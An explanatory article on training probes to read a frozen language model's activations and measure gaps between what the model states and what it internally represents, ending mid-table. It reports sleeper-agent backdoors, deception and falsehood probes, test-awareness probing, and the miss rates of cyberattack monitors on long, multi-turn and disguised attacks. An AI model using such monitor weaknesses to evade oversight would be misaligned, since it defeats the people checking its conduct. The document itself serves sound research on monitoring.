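# Reading a frozen language model's activations to measure gaps between what it says and what it represents

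## What does it mean to read a property from a frozen language model?

A probe is a small neural network, sometimes just a single equation, that researchers train to predict one property from the internal numbers of a larger neural network. For a language model, the property might be whether a statement is true, how likely an answer is to be correct, or whether the prompt looks like a test. In the 2010s, language-processing researchers used probes mainly to find out what grammatical information a network held. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes how safety researchers have since used probes to separate a model's internal state from its overt behaviour, on the premise that some safety-relevant information is easier to read from the model's internal numbers than to get by asking it.

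### From text to token scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It converts each token in a prompt into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through many layers, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in". "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. To generate text, a program selects a likely token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

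Each layer does two things. Its attention step carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so that the vector at "Orleans" takes in information from "New". Its feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their result to the vector that is already there. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, follow the common practice of calling this running total the residual stream. After two layers, the stream at one position is

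starting vector + attention₁ + feed-forward₁ + attention₂ + feed-forward₂

In an invented example with three numbers per vector, a stream starts at (0.2, −0.1, 0.5). Attention adds (0.1, 0.4, 0.0), the feed-forward step adds (0.0, −0.2, 0.3), and the next layer receives the sum, (0.3, 0.1, 0.8). These values are the model's activations, and it computes them afresh for every input.

Real streams are much wider. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, all writing into a stream of 4,096 numbers per position. The same paper explains that many experiments look at the last token of the prompt because attention in these models only reaches backwards. The last position is therefore the only one with access to the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next token from that position alone.

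After its last layer, the model multiplies the resulting vector by a large table of weights called the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits of 5 for "Louisiana", 2 for "Texas" and 0 for "banana", the probabilities would be roughly 95%, 5% and under 1%.

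Anyone with access to the token scores can inspect them without a probe. The reason to probe the residual stream is that it holds more information than the scores show. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists earlier work in which probes recovered the grammatical structure of sentences from the stream, and even the correct answer when the model produced a wrong one.

### Frozen weights and read-only probes

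A language model computes new activations for each text it processes. Its weights, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input, persist from one prompt to the next, and training the model means adjusting them. In a frozen model, the weights stay fixed while the probe is trained and used.

*Before the Choice* (2026), for example, kept the weights of Google's Gemma 4 31B fixed and, at the last token of the prompt, just before the model's first answer, recorded 62 vectors of 5,376 numbers each (about 333,000 numbers per prompt). The study then recomputed the token scores from the recorded vectors and required that the model's choice between answers A and B stay the same and that no score in the vocabulary differ by more than 0.25. Without such a check, a bug in the recording software could leave a probe working on numbers that had little to do with the answer.

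Freezing matters partly because a probe fits one particular set of weights. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) fitted a probe to a base model, then kept the probe unchanged while training the model further on a coding reward. The probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714. With a new probe fitted at each stage, the score fell only to 0.792, so about half of the loss came from a mismatch between the old probe and the changed model. A probe may therefore need refitting after further training, even if the information is still there.

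If training changes the model during the measurement, the measurement itself may have put the property into the activations. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026), which concerns models of physical environments rather than language, points out that reading from a frozen network cannot create the content being measured. Freezing the network gives less protection against misleading results from the probe, because a sufficiently complex probe can work out a property from separate pieces of information that the model never combined.

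A probe is read-only when its output does not return to the model. The software copies a vector from the residual stream for the probe, and the model continues with the original. Given the same prompt, weights and random choices, the model generates the same text with or without the probe. The probe is no longer read-only in this sense if someone adds a vector back into the stream, or uses the readings to choose between answers or to train the model. Some writers informally call a read-only probe a "window" into the model, but "probe" is the usual word in the research literature.

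Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the term "linear classifier probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, and made sure that the measurements never influenced the network. In ResNet-50, one of the image classifiers they studied, a probe near the input misidentified 94% of photographs, and the error rate fell almost steadily to 31% at the last of the sixteen blocks they measured. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea to two slightly earlier studies, by Köhn (2015) and by Gupta and colleagues (2015), which trained classifiers on fixed word vectors.

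Alain and Bengio's result looks odd at first, because no layer can contain more information about the input image than the layer before it. They explained it by comparing a picture of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person needs the picture to recognize the lion quickly. Likewise, a linear probe measures how accessible a property is at a given layer, not how much information the layer holds.

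### Stated value and internal reading

Suppose a model answers a history question and adds "I am 95% sure". The stated value of its confidence is 95%: it is what the visible text says about the property. A probe trained to predict whether answers are correct takes the activations for the same answer and returns 70%. That figure is the internal reading, the probe's estimate of the same property. (Both numbers are invented.)

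The internal reading is an estimate by a second network, with errors of its own. Herrmann and Levinstein liken a probe to a method for inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. The probe takes only the activations as input, not the prompt, and its output depends on the examples researchers used to train it. Some properties also have no stated value. A model may produce a page of text that doesn't mention whether it is being tested, so there is nothing to compare the reading with unless someone asks.

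### AUROC and calibration error

Papers report most probe results as one of two numbers. One is AUROC, which some papers write as AUC. It measures how well a detector ranks cases, as the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. For example, if a probe scores three lies at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest statements at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the lie has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

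AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every probe score would leave it unchanged, although a reading of 0.45 would suggest something quite different from 0.9. A user also can't tell from a high AUROC how many false alarms to expect. If 10 of 1,010 statements are lies, a threshold that catches 9 of them and flags 5% of the honest statements produces 59 alarms, 50 of which are false.

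Calibration error is the average distance between stated probabilities and how often the statements are correct. The usual version, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into groups by stated probability. For example, if a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, the distance for that group is 20 percentage points. If it gives another 100 answers with 60% confidence and gets 55 right, the distance is 5 points. The groups are the same size, so the ECE is the simple average of the two distances, 12.5 points or 0.125.

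A model's stated confidence can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly and says it is "70% sure" of every answer, its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones is 0.5 because its stated confidence never varies. So even if a probe ranks answers better than the model's stated confidence does, this does not show that the stated confidence is too high or too low.

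### Decodable, used, believed

Accounts of probing often conflate three claims that each need different evidence: that a probe can decode a property from the activations, that the model uses the property, and that the model believes it.

A property is decodable if a probe can recover it from activations the probe has not seen before, and does so better than a suitable baseline. In the terms of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the activations then carry information about the property, much as smoke carries information about fire. For example, a probe by Li and colleagues recovered the state of the board, with an error rate of 1.7%, from a model trained on Othello games. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a probe's failure is poor evidence that the information is absent, since a different probe might find it. A successful probe may have detected something that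 merely accompanies the property in the training examples. Herrmann and Levinstein note that on any practical set of test sentences, "true" will largely coincide with "true and easy to verify online" or "accepted by most Westerners".

Whether the model uses the property depends on what later computation does with it. *Probes and Validity*, a short online note, lists ways in which a readable feature can go unused. It may be a side effect of some other computation, arise too late to affect the output, or sit in a part of the stream that the output never draws on. A LessWrong post, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, reports a large gap between what a probe could read from Llama 3.1 8B and how the model behaved. A linear probe at layer 15 distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two types) of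 97.4%, but the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. The probe's balanced accuracy implies that it identified at least 94.8% of the unanswerable questions, so the use of different measures doesn't explain the gap, provided both results come from similar questions. The gap doesn't show that the model ignores the information, which might affect the wording of the answer without leading to a refusal. The probe might also be responding to phrasing that is typical of unanswerable questions.

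*Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) found a similar discrepancy with geometric relations and tested whether it arose because the model favoured certain answer labels regardless of the input. Correcting for that preference narrowed the gap between probe and output but did not close it. The researchers also tried LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, which improved the model's answers substantially. They did not conclude that the model had only needed a way to express information it already had, because LoRA can alter the activations as well as the way the model turns them into text. Determining whether a model uses a property generally requires an intervention, in which the experimenter alters the activations and records how the output changes.

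Decodability is enough for some purposes. A probe used as an alarm only has to go off at the right time, whatever role the signal plays in the model's computation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against judging a model's safety from probing results, but they defend probes as alarms. Their example is work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appears in the prompt. Simple linear probes picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. The artificial set-up may explain much of this result, though. MacDiarmid and colleagues argued that the trigger changed the activations so much that many directions would have separated the cases.

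Belief asks for more than either decoding or use. On one strict philosophical view, which *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* attributes to Fred Dretske, a state can only carry the information that something is so if it really is so. Beliefs can be false, so a belief must be something other than information in that sense. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a representation to count as belief-like:

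- accuracy, on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs
- coherence, so that a claim and its negation get opposite readings and a paraphrase gets the same one
- uniformity, so that the same method of decoding works for cities, numbers and people
- use, in that the representation helps to determine the output

All four requirements come in degrees. Accuracy alone has already proved misleading. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that classified simple factual sentences as true or false with high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein then added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", and accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had therefore not found a representation of truth that holds up under negation. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any language model meets their requirements, and think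 that if none does, talk of models' beliefs would probably not be very useful.

Popular accounts rarely keep to these distinctions. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, probed its model Mythos for awareness of being tested, and that Mythos "knew it was in a test" in 8% to 17% of cases. The probe measured how often the activations matched a pattern that Anthropic had associated with tests. Anthropic also suppressed the pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changed, which is evidence about whether the model uses it. Before calling this knowledge, one would also want to know whether the probe gives consistent results when the prompt is reworded and when the tests are of quite different kinds.

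## How is a single-property probe built and attached?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on two labelled groups of examples. They take the most care over the examples, because the probe will learn whatever separates the groups, even if that isn't the property they intended.

### Property, labels and examples

The property needs a definition narrow enough for two people to label the same example the same way. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognize "high-stakes" conversations, those in which a language model's output could have substantial real-world consequences. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, wanted to catch deception, but deception usually involves an intention that is hard to establish. They therefore trained their probes on a narrower target, knowing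 falsehoods, which are statements that the model making them represents as false.

The labels must come from a source other than the model's own statements about the property. If researchers labelled an answer as confident whenever the model wrote "I am sure", the probe would learn to predict that phrase, and comparing its reading with the model's words would be circular. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, labelled answers by the model Qwen3.5-9B for correctness. They had a larger model compare each answer with a reference answer under three differently worded prompts, and kept only the answers on which all three verdicts agreed. In a blind check of 100 answers, human labels matched the larger model's on 98.

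Hollinsworth and colleagues used contextual falsehoods, in which the assistant contradicts something already established in the conversation, such as a tool's output. This let them avoid most questions about what a particular model believes. Each label depends only on the transcript, so the same 163,016 transcripts can be used for many models. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

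Strict filtering gives cleaner labels but can exclude difficult cases. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10, then discarded those rated 4 to 7 and those on which GPT-4o reported low confidence. They filtered their evaluation data in the same way, so their results may not apply to borderline conversations.

Ideally, the examples come in pairs that differ only in the property. McKenzie and colleagues generated their training conversations with GPT-4o and found that its first attempts relied on particular words to convey high or low stakes. So they trained a second classifier that only counted words, and removed examples in which giveaways such as "minor" or "trivial" dominated. Such flaws are easy to miss, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found accidental correlations in their own data only when they tried a different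 kind of probe, whose few inputs were easier to inspect.

Part of the FIBS dataset shows how pairing examples can remove a cue that would reveal the label. Hollinsworth and colleagues took conversations with an honest or a deceptive answer and added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a deceptive one, and "No" is the reverse. Neither the final word nor the honesty of the first answer reveals the label on its own, so the probe needs information about whether the final word correctly describes the first answer. The researchers also controlled for transcript length and the number of messages.

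### Token, layer and scale

A 500-token conversation produces 500 vectors at each layer, so the designer must choose which ones the probe receives. Many probes use the last token, others average over all the tokens, and some use a particular stretch of the text. Liu and colleagues found that the usable signal for correctness was concentrated in the answer tokens, even when the prompt also contained a retrieved passage.

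Another option is to append a question about the property and read the activations after it. In tests on content moderation, question answering and sentiment, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports significantly higher accuracy with such a prompt than without one. Hollinsworth and colleagues often appended "Did you respond truthfully?" twice, once with "Yes." already filled in and once with "No.", and subtracted one probe score from the other. The subtraction removes any bias in the score from the rest of the conversation. With an appended question, however, the probe measures the model's state after it has processed a question about its own honesty, which may differ from its state while it was writing the original answer.

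McKenzie and colleagues chose the layer by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest, and settled on layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, simply used the layer halfway through the model, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used six layers between 30% and 90% of the way through. If researchers compare layers on the final test data, the best layer's score will be partly luck, so the comparison should use separate data.

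Before fitting a probe, researchers usually put the activations on a common scale. They can standardize each number in the activation vector by subtracting its mean over the training examples and dividing by its standard deviation. A coarser method, which Hollinsworth and colleagues used for their linear probes, divides the whole vector by the typical length of vectors at that layer. The constants in both methods come from the training examples and become part of the probe, which must apply the same ones to every new input.

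### A logistic probe worked by hand

The standard linear probe is a logistic regression. It turns a vector of activations **x** into a probability:

p = σ(**w** · **x** + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The probe has one weight in **w** for each activation in **x**, plus a constant b. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds the products and b, and uses σ to convert the total into a number between 0 and 1.

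Suppose that a model's vectors had only three numbers, and that a researcher wanted to predict whether its answers were correct. (All the values here are invented.) Two correct answers gave the vectors (2.5, 0, 0.5) and (1.5, 2, −0.5), and two wrong ones gave (0.5, 2, 1) and (−0.5, 0, 1). The class means are

correct: (2, 1, 0)  wrong: (0, 1, 1)

Subtracting the second mean from the first gives a simple set of weights, **w** = (2, 0, −1). The probability should be 50% halfway between the means, at (1, 1, 0.5). At that point, **w** · **x** is 2 + 0 − 0.5 = 1.5, so b must be −1.5.

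A new answer then arrives with the vector (1.5, 3, 0.6). Its total is

2 × 1.5 + 0 × 3 − 1 × 0.6 − 1.5 = 0.9

and σ(0.9) is about 0.71. The probe's reading is a 71% chance that the answer is correct. The 3 in the middle has no effect, because the two class means are equal in that position.

Weights taken directly from the class means give accurate probabilities only under special conditions, for example if both classes are equally common and form round clouds of the same standard size. Logistic regression instead adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which is −ln p for a correct answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. The new answer's loss is 0.34 if it is correct and 1.24 if it is wrong.

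To reduce the loss, the training program subtracts a small multiple of (p − y)**x** from the weights, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a multiple of 0.1, the weights become (1.89, −0.21, −1.04) and b becomes −1.57, which lowers the reading for this answer from 71% to about 50%. The middle weight changes the most because the middle activation was the largest. If the activations aren't on a common scale, those that are always large can dominate the training.

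Training repeats such steps over all the examples. Kramár and colleagues ran 1,000 steps on 3,175 prompts. A linear probe with thousands of weights can usually separate a few hundred training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random, so researchers test the probe on held-out data. Hollinsworth and colleagues used different source prompts for their training and validation transcripts, because near-copies would have made the probe look better than it was. *Speculative Probing* (2026) describes splitting the held-out data in half, with one half used to decide when to stop training and the other for the reported result.

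### Choosing a threshold

A probe used as an alarm needs a threshold above which a reading triggers it. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, chose the threshold that minimized a weighted error rate on validation data. They weighted missed attacks by 5, false alarms on legitimate security questions by 2, and false alarms on ordinary traffic by 50, because real attacks are rare and a probe that often flags harmless requests would be unusable.

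The weights can matter as much as the probe. In an earlier version of the study, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1, the design the researchers later selected raised false alarms on 0.21% of short ordinary prompts and missed 16.7% of short attacks. With a weight of 5, false alarms rose to 0.7% and misses fell to 8.6%.

Choosing a threshold doesn't make a probe's scores accurate as probabilities. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes were imperfectly calibrated, so to identify uncertain cases, they looked for scores near the median instead of near 0.5.

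### What larger probes add

A linear probe weighs each activation separately, so it can't represent a property that depends on how activations interact. Suppose a property is present when two activations have the same sign and absent when they have opposite signs. No choice of weights separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

A two-layer perceptron can detect whether x₁ and x₂, each either 1 or −1, have the same sign. It computes several weighted sums, replaces the negative ones with zero, and takes a weighted sum of the results. Two intermediate units are enough here, x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂. Once negative values are set to zero, the units add up to 2 when the signs match and 0 when they don't. The perceptron in the FIBS study has 256 such units.

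An attention probe learns which tokens to emphasize. It gives each token a relevance score s and a value v, both of which are weighted sums of that token's activations, and outputs

(e^s₁ v₁ + e^s₂ v₂ + …) / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …)

For instance, three tokens might have relevance scores of 0, 0 and 2 and values of −1, −1 and 3. The plain average of the values is 0.33, but the attention probe outputs 2.15 because the third token gets 79% of the weight. A probe may have several "heads", each with its own relevance scores and values, and add up their outputs.

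The benefit of attention over simpler ways of combining tokens varies. McKenzie and colleagues found that attention worked best overall of the designs they compared, but only slightly better than a plain average. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, got mixed results with one attention head, while eight heads mostly beat the average. On a second collection of datasets, eight heads were not clearly better than using only the last token.

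A covariance probe records which features occur together. Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* (2026) introduced the method for models of DNA, where a protein may bind only if a certain sequence sits on a loop in the molecule. Suppose one activation indicates the sequence and another indicates the loop. If the sequence and loop coincide, the activations at two positions might be (1, 1) and (0, 0). If they don't, the activations might be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Averaging over the positions gives (0.5, 0.5) in both cases. Multiplying the two activations at each position before averaging gives 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the probe can tell them apart.

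Goodfire reports that this beat plain averaging on two genomic tasks, in what it calls small-scale experiments. Hollinsworth and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. Their version joins the activations from all six layers at each token, compresses them to 64 numbers, and classifies the conversation using the average and covariance of these numbers across tokens. It gets information about token order only from the activations themselves.

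The axial probe, also from the FIBS study, is a small transformer that takes a grid of activations with one row per token and one column for each of the six layers. Each of its four blocks applies attention across tokens, so each position can draw on earlier ones, and then across layers at the same token. The score comes from the last token. Splitting attention into two steps saves computation. For 100 tokens, comparing every cell of the grid with every other would take 360,000 comparisons, whereas the axial design needs 63,600. The axial probe builds in fewer assumptions about how a model represents falsehood than any other probe in the study.

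These designs differ greatly in size. For a model with 4,096 numbers per vector, a set of six linear probes, one per layer, has 24,582 trainable parameters. The covariance probe has 3.2 million, a set of six perceptrons has 6.3 million, and the axial probe has 7.3 million.

### The cost of capacity

A larger probe can detect patterns that a linear one misses, but it may also compute the answer itself. Suppose a model's activations record the text "17 × 24 = 418". A large enough probe could learn to multiply, find that the product is 408 and report an error, even if the model never checked the multiplication. A linear probe is much less likely to do this because it can only compute a weighted sum of the activations.

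The same concern applies to contextual falsehoods. The activations contain traces of both the original fact and the assistant's later claim, and a probe with its own attention layers might learn to compare them. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore also tested their probes on falsehoods that can't be detected from the transcript alone. If a probe is only used to raise an alarm, it makes little difference whether the model or the probe detected the contradiction. But a probe meant to measure the gap between what a model says and what it represents will report gaps that aren't there if it detects contradictions itself.

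A probe with extra capacity can also overfit its training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several probes for high-stakes conversations. On data like the training set, an attention probe scored 0.996 and a logistic probe on averaged activations scored 0.993. On real conversations from another source, the attention probe fell to 0.755 and the logistic probe to 0.774. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe scored about 0.96 on conversations from that second source, using a 70-billion-parameter model, so model size may matter more here than the small difference between probe designs. McKenzie and colleagues also improved their probes noticeably by adding just 32 labelled examples of the kind of conversation the probes would monitor.

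Large probes often outperform small ones in comparisons for reasons unrelated to the activations. Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81 on a set of public datasets, while earlier researchers' logistic regression reached 0.94. Kramár's team attributed the difference to training settings it had tuned for much larger probes. In the FIBS study, the linear probes were still improving at the highest learning rate the researchers tried, so better tuning would probably have narrowed the gap.

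### One property per probe, several probes per pass

A logistic probe outputs one number, and the training labels alone determine what that number is meant to measure. A probe trained on correctness labels, for example, isn't meant to measure whether a prompt looks like a test. Even a single property may need more than one probe. Liu and colleagues trained separate correctness detectors for answers from memory and answers based on a retrieved passage, because the passage changed both the answers and the activations that predicted whether those answers were right.

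Keeping the probes separate also makes them easier to check and replace. Each one has its own validation data and a threshold that reflects how serious its errors are. Fine-tuning a model can put its probes out of date, as Leask and Al Moubayed point out. After an update, a developer might find that a confidence probe has deteriorated while a test-awareness probe still works, and withdraw only the confidence probe. If both were outputs of one shared network, refitting it for confidence could change the test-awareness output too. Decoders that answer free-text questions about activations are more flexible, but it is harder to validate their answers to every question someone might ask.

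Separate probes can still share the step that takes the most computation, which is running the language model. The model runs once, as it would without probes, and every probe reads the same activations. Using twenty logistic probes at one layer only means applying twenty sets of weights to the same vector. Liu and colleagues trained fifteen small networks on different combinations of signals from a single pass. When their system then retrieved a passage and answered again, it could reuse the signals saved from the first attempt.

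Running one more probe therefore takes very little compute. A logistic probe on a vector of 8,192 numbers needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitoring model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion, a million times as many, which matches the difference McKenzie and colleagues report. Attention probes also need little compute. Kramár and colleagues showed that a head can update its result as each token arrives, storing only the current weighted average and the total weight so far.

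Appended questions are an exception, because the language model has to process the extra tokens. Hollinsworth and colleagues scored each step of an AI agent's work with three questions, which required six short continuations, one for each combination of question and reply.

The saving comes with some loss of accuracy. When McKenzie and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

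### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how well probes work under the conditions of a commercial product. Their probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks, a property that is hard to isolate because an attacker and a security engineer may ask almost the same question. The researchers trained the probes only on fairly short prompts, but their tests included very long ones. They made most of these by adding a malicious request to a large body of harmless code. The harmless prompts in the long test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

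| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
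| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The linear probe failed because a few suspicious tokens hardly affect an average over hundreds of thousands. Attention has a similar weakness. In the invented example above, the last of three tokens had 79% of the weight. Among 10,000 tokens with a relevance score of 0, it would have less than 0.1%, and the output would drop from 2.15 to about −1. The paper's text describes the attention probe as triggering too often on long prompts, but its results table shows no false alarms and almost nine in ten attacks missed.

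MultiMax, one of the team's new designs, replaces the weighted average with the highest value that any single token reaches. This stops harmless text from diluting the signal, but one misleading token among a million is enough to cause a false alarm, and false alarms rose as a result. As a compromise, the rolling-window probe calculates an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and outputs the highest one. This reduces the influence of a single stray token and prevents text outside a window from affecting its average.

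Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it took 22 times as much compute. The rolling-window probe was nearly as accurate without the extra compute. But the researchers singled it out after seeing the test results, so its reported error may be slightly too low. They also searched through about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The best design had a weighted error of 2.53%. The search had an advantage over the team's handwritten designs because it used some long prompts for scoring.

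The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model monitors, and the findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. However, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a monitor, missed 14%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten attacks as innocent-looking stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%.

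The researchers combined the two detectors by having the probe handle prompts with clearly high or low scores and pass the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of prompts passed on (the paper gives 3% in one place), the combination had a lower error than either detector alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide and overlapped.

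## Why compare the probe's reading with what the model says?

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini look for requests for help with cyberattacks, which a careful reader could also find in the conversation, so the probes' advantage is lower cost. Someone who has read the conversation learns something from a probe only when its reading differs from the text and is correct.

A small experiment on LessWrong, *whack a mole with a broken hammer*, measured how much a probe adds to what the transcript reveals. It used logistic regression to predict a state that a small model had to track but that never appeared in the transcript. Always guessing the most common state gave 20% accuracy, predicting from the transcript alone gave 76.9%, and predicting from the activations gave 88.6%. The transcript therefore supplied most of the information, and the activations added about 12 percentage points. A better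 text-based predictor might have narrowed the difference.

### When a single reading is enough

Some monitoring doesn't require comparing the probe's reading with what the model says. For example, a company may want to check every conversation for many properties at once. *GateWatch* (2026) tested its monitoring method with 1,000 probes running alongside one model. Probes also work as a first filter for a language-model monitor, as in the Gemini study.

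In other cases, the model makes no statement to compare with the probe's reading. A probe that detects high-stakes conversations is useful even if neither the user nor the model mentions that a wrong answer about a drug dose could be dangerous.

Confidence is different, because models often state how confident they are and people act on those statements. Suppose a probe gives a 60% chance that an answer is correct. The user has fair warning if the model wrote "this is little better than a guess", but is misled if it wrote "I am 95% sure". The probe's reading is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires comparing it with the text.

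### Calculating the gap

The gap for a single answer is

gap = internal reading − stated value

In the invented example, the gap is 0.60 − 0.95 = −0.35. The gap is negative when the model's stated confidence is higher than the probe's reading, and positive when it is lower. A user who would act on an answer only if it had at least an 80% chance of being right would act if they relied on the stated 95%, but would check first if they relied on the probe's 60%.

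The subtraction makes sense only if both numbers are calibrated and measure the same property, at the same moment, on the same scale.

A probe can easily measure a different property from the one the model reports. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model would give conflicting answers if asked the same question ten times. Consistency is related to correctness, but a model can give the same wrong answer ten times. Subtracting the model's stated confidence that it is right from the probe's reading of its consistency would therefore mix two properties.

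The timing of the probe's reading matters because a model's confidence can change as it works. Ghosh and colleagues' probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, but a model usually states its confidence after answering. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations at one of nine numbered sentences and asked the model which one. They avoided the difference in timing by having their probe read the activations at the exact position where the model gives its answer.

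To compare a phrase such as "fairly confident" with the probe's reading, researchers have to convert it to a number on the same scale, and their choice of number changes every gap they calculate from that phrase.

Calibration takes more explaining, because an overconfident statement is often the reason for measuring the gap in the first place. Suppose that past records show that answers with a stated confidence of 95% are correct 80% of the time. The gap of −0.35 then has two parts:

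(0.80 − 0.95) + (0.60 − 0.80) = −0.15 − 0.20

The first part, −0.15, is the model's general overconfidence. Anyone with the records can correct it without a probe by reading "95%" as 80%. Only the second part, −0.20, is specific to this answer. If the probe is calibrated within the group of answers stated at 95%, the second part averages zero across the group, because probe readings above 80% balance those below it. A gap that has the same sign for almost every answer therefore suggests that one of the two numbers is miscalibrated, and isn't evidence that the activations distinguish good answers from bad ones.

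*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a case of general overconfidence. When the forecasting model EF-8B stated a probability of 0.93, its forecast was right 70% of the time. The calibration error was 0.093 for the stated probabilities and 0.044 for a probe. But relabelling "0.93" as 0.70 would also reduce the error, so these figures don't show how much the probe adds beyond this simple correction.

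Ghosh and colleagues' results are more relevant to the second part. On 842 questions, recalibrated stated confidence and the probe had almost the same calibration error (0.033 and 0.034), but the probe separated right answers from wrong ones better. They measured separation as the average squared distance between each confidence group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, which was 0.052 for the probe and 0.032 for stated confidence. Agreement among ten sampled answers scored higher than both, at 0.064, and requires no access to activations.

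The stated value can also depend on how one asks for it. Ghosh and colleagues asked five Qwen2.5 models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and for a decision to answer or pass. The results barely correlated across formats, with coefficients between −0.07 and 0.25. The number was 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but in 26.8% of those cases the same model chose to pass when a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and a pass scored zero. Under those rules, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that was 90% sure should have answered. The size of the gap between the probe's reading and the stated value, and sometimes its sign, will therefore depend on which format is used.

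### Sorting the disagreements

Many studies compare the overall accuracy of a probe with that of the model's answers instead of comparing them case by case. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined the disagreements that overall accuracy hides and produced an early taxonomy of them. In a talk of the same name, Casper (2023) gave the example of a model that is 70% accurate and a probe that is 75% accurate. The probe could be right and the model wrong in 15% of cases, and the reverse in 10%, so the difference in accuracy doesn't show that the model represents the truth but says something false in 5% of cases.

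The study used two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and three sets of questions:

- BoolQ, yes–no questions that people had typed into a search engine
- SciQ, science exam questions, each reduced to one right and one wrong option
- CREAK, true and false factual claims

The researchers used the probability the model gave to the correct answer as its "stated value", so the term here means an output probability, not a sentence about confidence. They compared this with the reading of a linear probe trained on the activations for each question and candidate answer. In their example, "Is Sting a police officer?", the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no", the correct answer, 0.20, which is 22% when only these two options are counted. The probe gave "yes" only a 10% chance of being correct.

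The researchers then divided each probability into thirds, which gives nine combinations:

| | Output confidently wrong | Output uncertain | Output confidently right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe confidently right | "Deception" | Heterogeneity | Agreement |
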